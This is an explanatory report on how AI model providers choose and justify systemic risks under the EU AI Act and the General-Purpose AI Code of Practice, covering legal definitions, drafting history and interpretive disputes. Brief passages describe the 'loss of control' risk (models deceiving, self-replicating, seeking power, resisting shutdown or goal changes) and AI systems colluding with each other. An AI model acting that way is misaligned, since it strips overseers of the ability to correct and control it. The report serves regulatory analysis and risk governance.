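# How providers of general-purpose AI models document and justify their choice of systemic risks under the EU Code of Practice

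## The legal duty and the Code of Practice

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Many of them concern AI systems, the finished products and services that people use. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, which are trained on large amounts of data and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Other companies build these models into their own products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market under its own name is its "provider". Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks", roughly harms on a very large scale.

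To meet this duty, any company about to release a frontier model in the EU must be able to say which large-scale harms it has considered, which it treats as systemic risks, and which it has left out and why. The articles of the Act define systemic risk but don't list specific risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary document from July 2025, specifies four risks that every company signing it must treat as systemic, and lets each company decide about all others.

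### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(2) of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a very unlikely harm can still be a serious risk if it would be bad enough. Systemic risk is narrower. Its definition in Article 3(65), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, has three parts, and a risk has to satisfy all of them.

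The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 3(64), these are capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models of this kind (wording from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The definition does not set a date for the comparison, so the standard changes as the most advanced models change. A capability that placed a model among the most advanced in 2024 may be ordinary two years later.

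It is less clear how strictly to read "specific to". On a strict reading, a harm that a much weaker model could cause just as well is not a systemic risk. On a looser reading, a harm qualifies if frontier capabilities make it materially more likely or more severe. The examples in recital 110 seem to favour the looser reading. (Recitals are the preamble of an EU law; they guide interpretation but impose no duties.) The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, lists these examples: lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, unintended issues of control over autonomous models, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale. Models well behind the frontier can also discriminate and produce disinformation, so the last example would hardly belong on the list if "specific to" meant "found only in" frontier models.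 A provider that excludes a harm because older models can also cause it is likely to face this objection.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm therefore need not be economic. The effects may be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider cannot leave out a harm merely because it has not happened yet.

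Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. A flaw that every application inherits from the model might meet this condition, but a fault confined to one customer's application probably would not.

All three conditions have to hold, so a provider can exclude a harm by showing that it fails one of them. None of the conditions has a numerical threshold, so the provider has to rely on argument and evidence.

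Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". Given the word "possible", the more natural reading is that a provider must examine a risk before setting it aside, rather than assess only the risks it already accepts as systemic. The word "sources" extends the assessment from the harm to whatever in the model or its circumstances could cause it. The provision also covers risks that stem from the model's development, as well as from its release or use, so some of the relevant events can occur before any customer has access.

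Article 55(1) contains three further duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

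### Which models are in the class

These duties apply only to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026), a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. High-impact capabilities are presumed once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes designation as a route for models that may pose systemic risks despite falling below the compute threshold. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art.

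The same FAQ gives 10^23 operations as the indicative level at which a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, counts as general-purpose. The systemic-risk threshold is a hundred times higher. These figures and their explanations come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority over the Act's interpretation.

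Some features of the scope catch companies by surprise:

- An open-source licence frees a provider from certain other duties under Chapter V, but not if the model is in the systemic-risk class.
- A company outside the EU is a provider if it places its model on the EU market, and access through an API or a cloud service is enough for that.
- In-house use can also count as placing on the market, when the internal process is essential for a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union.
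- A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The compute presumption concerns capabilities in general, so it does not show whether a given model could help someone build a weapon, manipulate voters or do anything else in particular. Classification requires the provider to carry out an assessment but does not determine what the assessment will find.

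### Contesting the class and excluding a risk

A provider can argue that its model presents no systemic risks and should therefore be outside the class of models with systemic risk. For a model in the class, it can also argue that the model does not pose a particular systemic risk and that this risk should be off the list. These two claims go through different procedures and have different consequences.

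According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Article 52(2) lets the provider submit with this notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model as a whole, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. The Commission reads this somewhat more generously than the text, and says a provider above the compute threshold may also argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

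The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission decides whether to accept its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the compute threshold. Contesting the classification therefore does not delay the duties, and a provider that waits for the decision before starting its risk assessment risks breaching them.

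No comparable procedure exists for the claim about one risk. The provider decides this in its own risk assessment, without needing advance approval from any authority. All four duties under Article 55(1) still apply, as does the duty to assess every other possible systemic risk. For a model already in the class, the provider has to document this decision for each risk, and the AI Office may later want to examine it.

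Evidence on one claim may be only weak evidence on the other. Poor results in biology would be relevant to whether a model poses a biological-weapons risk, but they would do little to take it out of a class that depends on its general level of capability. A failed attempt to contest the classification under Article 52(2) also does not establish that any particular risk is present. A rejection under Article 52(3) means that the provider did not show that the model has no systemic risks, which is much harder than showing that it lacks a particular one.

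### Where the Code came from

The Act leaves most of the method to codes of practice, whose drafting the AI Office encourages and facilitates under Article 56(1). Article 56(2), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, directs the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, to aim for codes that cover "at least the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". Article 53 sets out the duties of all providers of general-purpose models, such as technical documentation. Under points (c) and (d) of Article 56(2), a code should help identify the type, nature and sources of systemic risks at Union level, and should set out measures for assessing and managing them, including how to document that work. The documentation that providers now prepare is therefore based on the Act as well as the Code.

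Independent experts wrote the Code in what the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls a multi-stakeholder process. Over 1,000 stakeholders gave input, including model providers, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations, according to the July 2025 announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Paragraph 9 of *Article 56* required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but it appeared on 10 July, about ten weeks late. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules instead.

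The Code of Practice has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and Safety and Security is for the few whose models are classified as having systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs is called a "Signatory". A provider can sign only part of the Code, as xAI did with the Safety and Security chapter.

### The legal effect of signing

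Article 55(2) allows a provider to rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" with its duties until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one receives a "presumption of conformity" to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question, which means the authority must treat the provider as having met its obligations unless it can show otherwise. Article 55(2) does not give this presumption to providers that follow a code.

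In recital 41 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, the European Parliament and Council wrote that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The earlier claim in the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that EU regulators "will assume" that providers who follow the Code meet the corresponding legal requirements is very close to the presumption they rejected. A Signatory that has followed every step of the Code in choosing its risks therefore has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still conclude that it wrongly left a risk out.

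The same regulation left a loose end. Article 56(6) used to allow the Commission to approve a code by implementing act (a binding Commission measure on how to apply a law) and so give it "general validity within the Union", as the earlier text on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows. The European Parliament and Council removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Article 55(2), however, still refers to "an approved code of practice", although the procedure for approval is gone. Recital 41 points to the likely answer, since it describes providers as able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". The Code meets that description: the Commission and the Board have both confirmed its adequacy. (Anyone who quotes the recital should note that it cites Article 54(2) for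 this point, apparently a slip for Article 55(2).)

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55(1), but it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The European Commission expects it to argue why those means are adequate. If it leaves out a risk, it therefore has to explain how it searched for risks and why that search was good enough, whereas a Signatory could point to the Code's procedure.

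In practice, the Code may well be the point of comparison for non-signatories too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Safety and Security chapter as the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. A provider that uses a different method would benefit from explaining where and why it departs from the Code.

### When the duties apply

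The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. For that year, it also promised that the AI Office would treat Signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and not as having broken the Code. From 2 August 2026, the Commission enforces full compliance, including through fines.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed other parts of the Act but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that depends mostly on what a system is used for, now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

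Under Article 111(3), providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Until then, the lack of a systemic-risk assessment for a model released in 2024 is not in itself a breach of Article 55, but it would be for a model released in September 2025.

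## Which risks the Code names and which it leaves to the provider

A Signatory identifies risks using two lists in Appendix 1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Appendix 1.4 lists four "specified systemic risks", which the Signatory must treat as identified for every model the chapter covers. Appendix 1.1 lists five broad types of risk, with examples. The Signatory uses these to compile its own list of candidate risks, then decides which are systemic. Measure 2.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires both steps, so a provider that covers only the four specified risks has not finished identifying its risks.

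### The four specified risks

Each definition in the final English text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a few lines long, and its exact wording determines what a provider has to examine.

The CBRN risk is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear "attacks or accidents". This includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon or material to using it.

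Loss of control means humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, power-seeking behaviour, and a model autonomously creating or improving other AI models. This definition is the only one of the four without a qualifier of size, such as "large-scale" or "significantly", so a provider would find it hard to argue that a foreseeable loss of control is too small to fall within it.

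Cyber offence covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. As with CBRN, a model can contribute by lowering barriers or increasing impact, for example by automatically finding vulnerabilities, generating exploits or scaling attacks. Help with one routine intrusion would probably fall outside the definition.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. It also mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics". The words "strategic" and "targeting" narrow the definition,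 so a model that gives voters wrong information by mistake may harm an election without meeting it.

The Code's glossary gives "including" a stricter meaning than it has in ordinary use. The items that follow the word are a minimum, and there may be others. On that reading, a provider has examined only part of the CBRN risk if it tested whether its model lowers barriers for novices but not whether it makes experts more dangerous.

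A Signatory cannot drop a specified risk on the grounds that its model performs poorly in the relevant field. Poor performance may show that the risk is low and acceptable, but the Signatory makes that finding in the later stages of analysis. Measure 4.1 also requires Signatories to define measurable systemic risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. For other systemic risks, they may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

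### The five types and their examples

Appendix 1.1 takes its five types from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). They concern fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety, and society as a whole. The appendix describes them as distinct but sometimes overlapping. On their own they are too broad to guide a search, so the examples do most of the work:

- major accidents, and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure, economic security, the environment and non-human welfare;
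- risks to public mental health, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy and personal data;
- risks to democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power;
- risks from illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII).

Signatories "will draw upon" these examples when they compile their list under Measure 2.1. The measure describes a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", which suggests that a provider may leave off an example that its model plainly could not cause, but "will draw upon" could also be read as a duty to list every example. A model that produces only text, for instance, cannot itself generate an intimate image, although it might help someone operate a tool that does. Even such easy cases tend to need a sentence of explanation,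 so it is safer for a provider to enter every example as a candidate and record what it decided about each.

Other risks can overlap with the specified ones. A provider that has assessed harmful manipulation, for example, has covered part of the risk to democratic processes, but it still has to consider the rest, such as voters being misinformed by accident.

### How the lists changed between drafts

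Over eight months, the drafters arrived at a list of four mandatory risks and left the others open. They moved illegal discrimination off the mandatory list and changed several times what providers had to do about risks outside it.

| Version | Systemic in every case | Outside the fixed list | What the provider does with the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Infrastructure and system reliability; privacy, surveillance, CSAM and NCII; other large-scale harms | "Commit to considering" in one provision, "invited to draw from" in another |
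| March 2025 | Four risks, without discrimination | Fundamental-rights risks, CSAM and NCII, among others | "Potential consideration" |
| July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Any other risk under the five types | "Will draw upon" the examples |

The first draft of the Code, which the European Commission published in November 2024, contained a taxonomy of systemic risks. Under Measure 6, Signatories committed to "draw from the elements of this taxonomy" as the basis for their assessment, and a recital described the taxonomy as non-exhaustive. Mondaq's law-firm summary, *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists large-scale discrimination as one of the categories. The treatment of sexual imagery was still undecided. In the official feedback survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could propose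 risks for "the main taxonomy" and say how it should address AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* separated "selected" risks from "additional" ones. Illegal discrimination was one of the five selected risks. The drafters had in mind automated decisions about large numbers of people, and models that might pass discriminatory patterns on to many downstream systems.

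The drafters also disclosed how they chose the five risks. They applied the legal definition and considered the nature of each risk, such as its speed and irreversibility. They then asked three practical questions: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess it. The characteristics of systemic risk in the final Appendix 1.2 do not include these practical tests. A provider therefore cannot rely on that appendix to justify excluding a risk on the grounds that no established method exists for measuring it.

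The December draft was inconsistent about the additional risks. Section 3.3 committed Signatories to considering them, while Commitment 7, the provision on identifying risks, only invited them to do so. Neither required a provider to give reasons for leaving one out. Providers had to supply and justify risk tiers only for the risks they had identified, so the AI Office would have received little information about the others. In a box in the same draft, the AI Office noted that systemic risk needed a uniform interpretation for all providers, including non-signatories, and that the lists might ultimately belong in its own guidelines.

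In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) changed the verb, so that under Commitment II.3 Signatories would be "selecting and further characterising" risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". The commitment did not require them to explain why they had not selected a risk. The draft cut the fixed list to four risks. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample document that the evaluation organisation based mainly on this draft, also has four risk categories. Fundamental-rights risks went into a separate appendix headed "Other types of risks for potential consideration". However, the preamble stated that the absence of a specific measure in the Code "does not absolve" providers from their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

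The final text dropped the word "selecting". Under Measure 2.1, a Signatory compiles a list of risks, analyses their nature and sources, and uses that analysis to identify which are systemic. Like the earlier versions, the measure does not explicitly require a written reason for each risk left out. But a provider that follows these steps will have analysed each listed risk before rejecting it, so it should have a reason to give. Commitment 7 separately covers what the provider must report.

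### The dispute over fundamental rights

In CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), the European branch of the Centre for Democracy and Technology, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and other organisations and academics wrote to Executive Vice-President Virkkunen of the European Commission to protest against the March draft. They said that several of the legislators behind the Act had expressed similar concerns in a letter published on 25 March 2025. These legislators included representatives of the Spanish Council Presidency and the members of the European Parliament who had led the negotiations on the Act.

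Their most practical argument was that leaving out a risk at the start would weaken several later safeguards. Under the March draft, external assessors would examine only the risks that the provider had identified, and a provider could withhold information from downstream companies about risks it had not selected. The signatories also had evidence of which risks providers tend to choose when the decision is theirs. They wrote that, with one exception, the company safety frameworks the drafters had cited made no meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse content. Meta's and Google's frameworks omitted bias and discrimination.

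The legal argument was that Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights alongside public health and security, so no faithful reading of the definition could exclude them. This is a convincing objection to leaving out fundamental rights altogether, but it doesn't show that any particular rights harm is systemic, because the definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The signatories tried to answer this point by citing Article 51, under which a model can be classified as having systemic risk because of its impact, but that article classifies models rather than individual risks.

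In a statement published with the final text and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Chairs and Vice-Chairs of the working groups that drafted the Code called specificity to the most advanced capabilities "the core component" of the definition of systemic risk. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. On this view, covering every serious harm from AI would draw the Code's focus away from the dangers that only the newest models bring.

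Whether discrimination passes this test is partly an empirical question. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger models showed more prejudice against speakers of a US dialect, even though they understood the dialect better. If that pattern holds for current models, at least some discrimination gets worse as capabilities improve, and a provider could not dismiss it as a defect that will disappear in better models. This one finding does not show that every rights risk passes the test, but it is evidence against excluding rights risks as a category.

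The drafters also justified the March text's optional list by arguing that other parts of the Act and other laws would address these risks better. They cited the Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms in the EU and has its own concept of systemic risk. They also held that harms to rights appear more clearly in a finished system than in a model. This is plausible for a hiring tool, where much depends on how an employer uses it, but weaker for bias that a model acquires in training and carries into every product built on it. The drafters themselves had described that mechanism in December. The civil-society signatories replied that the Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks even if others also have a duty to address them.

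Industry objected largely to the resources that compliance would take. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German lobby register, criticised provisions that went beyond the Act and would draw on "finite risk management resources" without clear added value. This criticism concerned the draft in general, but it applies especially to an open list of risks. Under the final Code, a provider must prepare separate scenarios, model evaluations, a risk estimate and acceptance criteria for each systemic risk it identifies. It cannot predict how many times it must do this work if it does not know which risks the AI Office will expect to see.

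Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, did not want the list confined to extreme dangers. In its comments on the March draft in *EU AI Act*, it objected to the selected risks and wanted companies to concentrate on "more immediate concerns" instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. Its priorities were closer to those of the civil-society groups, though like the rest of industry, it wanted workable duties.

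### What the final text conceded

Civil society gained a requirement that Signatories look for risks to fundamental rights. The Code dropped the label "potential consideration", Signatories must now use all five types of harm from the Act to search for risks, and the examples include non-discrimination, CSAM and NCII. Rights also appear in Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk, including discriminatory bias and capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". These additions make it hard for a Signatory to claim that it had no reason to consider discrimination.

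The drafters did not restore discrimination to the mandatory list of four risks, and the provider still makes the initial decision about every other risk. That was the main concession to industry. Appendix 1.2 also lists specificity to high-impact capabilities first among the essential characteristics of a systemic risk, as the Chairs had wanted. According to a recital, other EU laws complement the chapter, but nothing in Measure 2.1 allows a provider to omit a risk merely because another law covers it.

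Much of the dispute was over the phrase "specific to", but the final text does not explain how strictly to read it. Where Appendix 1 is unclear, the recital on interpretation refers Signatories to the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk, and requires them to read the chapter together with any guidance from the AI Office. On the day the Code was published, the Chairs asked for a narrower official interpretation, which suggests they did not think their own text had secured one.

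## Choosing the systemic risks step by step

Measure 2.1 requires a provider to identify systemic risks in two ways. Under point (1), it compiles candidate risks (a), analyses them (b) and identifies which are systemic (c). Under point (2), it adds the four specified systemic risks regardless of the results under point (1), so it cannot exclude any of the four at this stage. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call these four risks a "mandatory floor".

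The provider must complete this process at least once before placing the model on the market. If it later judges the risks unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to identify risks again and add new safeguards.

### Compiling the candidate risks

Under point (1)(a), a provider lists risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". Because of the word "could", it can list a risk without proof of harm. The provider starts from the five types of risk and their examples. It must then take into account information about AI models in general, such as research literature, incident databases and interviews with experts or affected groups. It must also take into account information about its own model and "similar models", which the Code's glossary defines by their capabilities, propensities and affordances, regardless of who made them. A serious incident or near miss involving a competitor's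 model can therefore lead the provider to list a risk. The provider must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and any initiative the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

In a recital on the precautionary principle, signatories recognise that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and the pace of research when they identify risks. A provider should therefore consider how people are likely to use the model both at release and some time afterwards.

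The Code does not specify how broadly to define each candidate risk. A provider could list "risks to democratic processes" as one entry, or separately list wrong answers about voting procedures, mass-produced partisan comments and slanted summaries of party programmes. A broad entry takes less work and makes it easier to consider the combined effect. But it may group risks that work in quite different ways, and a provider might drop the whole entry because wrong answers about voting are rare, without having examined the partisan comments.

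Narrow entries avoid that mistake, but they let a provider cut a large risk into pieces that each look too small to have a significant impact. Later stages might not correct this, because pieces the provider has already discarded may never enter the judgement on overall systemic risk that Measure 4.1 requires. A sensible approach is to split a candidate where its parts have different causes or affect different people, and to check whether related parts would meet the definition together before excluding them.

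### Before or after safeguards

A model may be able to write convincing instructions for stalking someone but refuse almost all requests for them because its provider trained it to. The provider then has to decide whether to assess the risk with or without those refusals.

The Code favours judging a model's systemic risks without counting its mitigations. Under Measure 1.2, a provider identifies and analyses risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds mitigations if they are not. According to the glossary, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, "model" in risk assessment generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no mitigations. Appendix 1.3 also lists the theft of a model and the removal of its guardrails as possible sources of systemic risk, and an assessment that assumed the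 guardrails would stay in place would miss both.

It is better to give credit for safeguards when deciding whether a risk is acceptable than when choosing which risks to assess. Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test whether their safeguards withstand attack, but only as part of evaluating the systemic risks they have identified. Excluding a risk because of a safeguard is therefore circular, since the provider would no longer have to test that safeguard under the Code. There is still a case for considering safeguards earlier, because customers use the released version and providers could spend more time on dangers that safeguards do not already prevent. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) also note in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a model with near-perfect guardrails might not pose systemic risk at all, although they make the point about classifying models.

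Filtered training data is a harder case. Measure 5.1 counts filtering as a safety mitigation, but a provider that filtered the data before training may have no unfiltered version of the model to assess. The provider can reasonably assess the model as trained if it also checks whether someone could use fine-tuning to add the abilities that filtering kept the model from learning.

### Risks that depend on other companies' products

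Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise once another company has combined the model with particular tools and deployed it in a particular setting. They write about AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The other company's choices matter a great deal for these systems.

A risk's dependence on other companies' products is a reason to make modest predictions about it, but a weak reason to exclude it. The legal definition requires that a systemic risk can spread across the value chain, so this dependence is almost part of what makes a risk systemic. The Code's recital on context also extends the assessment to the surrounding system and software "as reasonably foreseeable". Some problems are also easier to solve in the model. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that reproduces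 sensitive training data, where a fix in the model is more reliable than separate fixes by every company that builds on it.

The Code's rules on testing suggest a possible limit on which risks count as foreseeable. Appendix 3.2, as reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition, requires tests to match the model's expected use. That includes integrations that are planned or under consideration, and those that companies already use for similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out the same use of its own model. The rule governs evaluation, but a provider could also apply it when identifying risks, and would then not have to consider every product that someone might build. For example, it would keep a risk from automated recruitment on the list if recruitment companies already use comparable models, even if it has no such customer yet.

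Some risks arise only when more than one company's model is involved. Hacker and colleagues distinguish failures of a single widely used model from failures that several models share, for example because they learned from similar data. They also describe risks that arise when a company builds a model into a large platform or a public institution. A provider that looks only at its own model would tend to find the single-model failures and miss the others. Appendix 1.3 lists "interactions with other AI models" among the sources of risk, which gives the provider a reason to look further.

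### Analysing nature and sources

Under point (1)(b), the provider analyses the characteristics of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.2.1 lists three "essential" characteristics, which are the parts of the legal definition of systemic risk: specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact on the Union market, and spread at scale across the value chain.

Karathanasis's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* criticises the use of both "high-impact" and "significant impact", because this can confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effects. "High-impact" describes how a model's capabilities compare with those of other models, while "significant impact" describes the harm. For example, a model can have high-impact capabilities in mathematics that pose very little danger.

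Hacker and colleagues reject reading "Union market" as limited to economic effects, partly because the Act also aims to protect fundamental rights. They admit that the wording is not conclusive, since it still seems to require some effect on the market. Even so, a provider would have a weak argument for excluding a harm only because it is not commercial.

They describe spread as "vertical", meaning that the harm passes from a model into the services built on it. A false story that goes viral among users of one social network spreads differently, so that alone would not show that the model's impact can propagate through the value chain.

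Appendix 1.2.2 then lists six "contributing" characteristics:

- **Capability-dependent:** the risk grows with model capabilities or may emerge at their frontier.
- **Reach-dependent:** the risk grows as the model reaches more people.
- **High velocity:** harm can occur quickly, possibly before anyone can respond.
- **Compounding or cascading:** one harm may set off others in turn.
- **Difficult or impossible to reverse:** the damage persists, or takes extraordinary effort to undo.
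- **Asymmetric impact:** a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not specify how many of these a systemic risk should have, or how to weigh them. They are most useful for borderline candidates. For instance, a provider that is unsure whether an impact would be significant has a reason to keep the risk on the list if nobody could reverse that impact.

The analysis also covers the possible sources of a risk, and Appendix 1.3 lists 37 of them in three groups. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as planning over long periods or controlling physical systems. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as inventing facts or resisting changes to its goals. The last group covers affordances (roughly, what a model's set-up and surroundings make possible) and other features of its context. Examples are access to tools, the number of users and the balance between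 attackers and defenders.

An entry on this list does not prove that a systemic risk exists, and the glossary defines a source as a factor that may work "alone or in combination". The combinations matter most. A tendency to invent facts may do little harm in a research prototype, but much more in a model that answers medical questions for millions of people who cannot check what it says. For each candidate risk, a provider can trace which capability, propensity and circumstance would have to combine to cause the harm. It can also start from each source and ask whether it suggests a risk missing from the first list. A tendency to collude with other AI systems, for example, might lead a provider to consider price-fixing by automated sellers, which would come under economic security.

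### Are the essential characteristics conditions?

In point (1)(c), the provider identifies the systemic risks "based on" this analysis. Appendix 1.2 describes all the characteristics it lists as considerations that "inform" identification, which seems to let a provider weigh them against each other. If so, a very severe risk might count as systemic even if it were barely specific to high-impact capabilities.

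The better reading is that a risk must have all three essential characteristics. Each refers directly to Article 3(65), which combines them in one definition, and the glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation of the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues also treat them as criteria a risk must meet. On this reading, the word "inform" fits the contributing characteristics well but describes the essential ones only loosely.

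A provider can therefore exclude a risk that clearly fails one condition. Under the Code's recital on interpretation, however, Signatories who are in doubt should read Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm. Together with the precautionary principle, this suggests that a provider should keep a severe risk on the list when it cannot tell whether a condition holds. Measure 2.1 does not prevent a provider from going further and treating a risk as systemic even if it doubts that the definition requires this.

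### What "specific to high-impact capabilities" requires

Providers are likely to justify most exclusions by arguing that much weaker models already cause the harm, so it is not specific to high-impact capabilities and they may leave it off the list.

Whether this works depends on what "specific to" means. The drafting Chairs, who asked the Commission to confine the duties to frontier-specific risks, favoured a narrow reading. At its strictest, this reading excludes any kind of harm that weaker models can also cause. The narrow reading gives weight to the word "specific". It also has a practical basis, because safeguards on a handful of frontier models may not reduce a harm much if dozens of models outside the systemic-risk class cause it just as readily.

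The wide reading starts from the rest of the definition, in which a model's "reach" and harm to fundamental rights both count. Neither depends on a model being more capable than older ones. In the version that Hacker and colleagues describe, a risk qualifies if it comes from capabilities present in the most advanced models, even if those capabilities are as ordinary as producing text. The European Commission's web page for the Code describes systemic risks as "risks from the most advanced models", which would fit this reading, but this is a short description for the public rather than a considered legal position.

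Appendix 1.2.2 offers some further support for the wide reading. It lists growth with capabilities, or emergence at the frontier, as only a contributing characteristic, which implies that a risk could be systemic without it. If "specific to" already required such growth or emergence, the entry would be redundant. On the other hand, reach and fundamental rights appear in the part of the definition about impact, and a risk must also meet the specificity condition. That condition would exclude almost nothing if any ability found in an advanced model were enough to meet it.

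Hacker and colleagues settle on an "increase test", which falls between the two. They ask whether the level of risk, meaning the combined probability and severity of harm, is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. A risk that is roughly equal in both is not systemic, "even if the risk level itself is high in absolute terms". The test fits the Act's definition of risk and recital 110, under which systemic risks grow with model capabilities.

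They would prefer a wider definition because older models can also do severe damage, and they cite image models well behind the frontier that people use to create fake nudes. Their conclusion that the increase test nonetheless prevails is more credible because it goes against their own preference. They rely partly on the Commission's guidelines, which they read as assuming that only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities. They also cite the capabilities in Appendix 1.3, which they consider too specialised to include mere text production. This last point is weaker, since that list also includes using tools and processing several kinds of media, which many less advanced models can do.

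The increase test seems the safest test for a provider to use, but it has no official status. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty about systemic risk rather than resolving it. A provider that excludes a risk under the increase test should therefore also know whether that risk would count under the wide reading.

The test compares the provider's model with weaker models, which have to be below the frontier. High-impact capabilities include those that "match" the most advanced models, so a provider cannot exclude a risk by showing that a rival's equally advanced model also poses it. Otherwise, every leading provider could point to the others and none would have to assess the risk.

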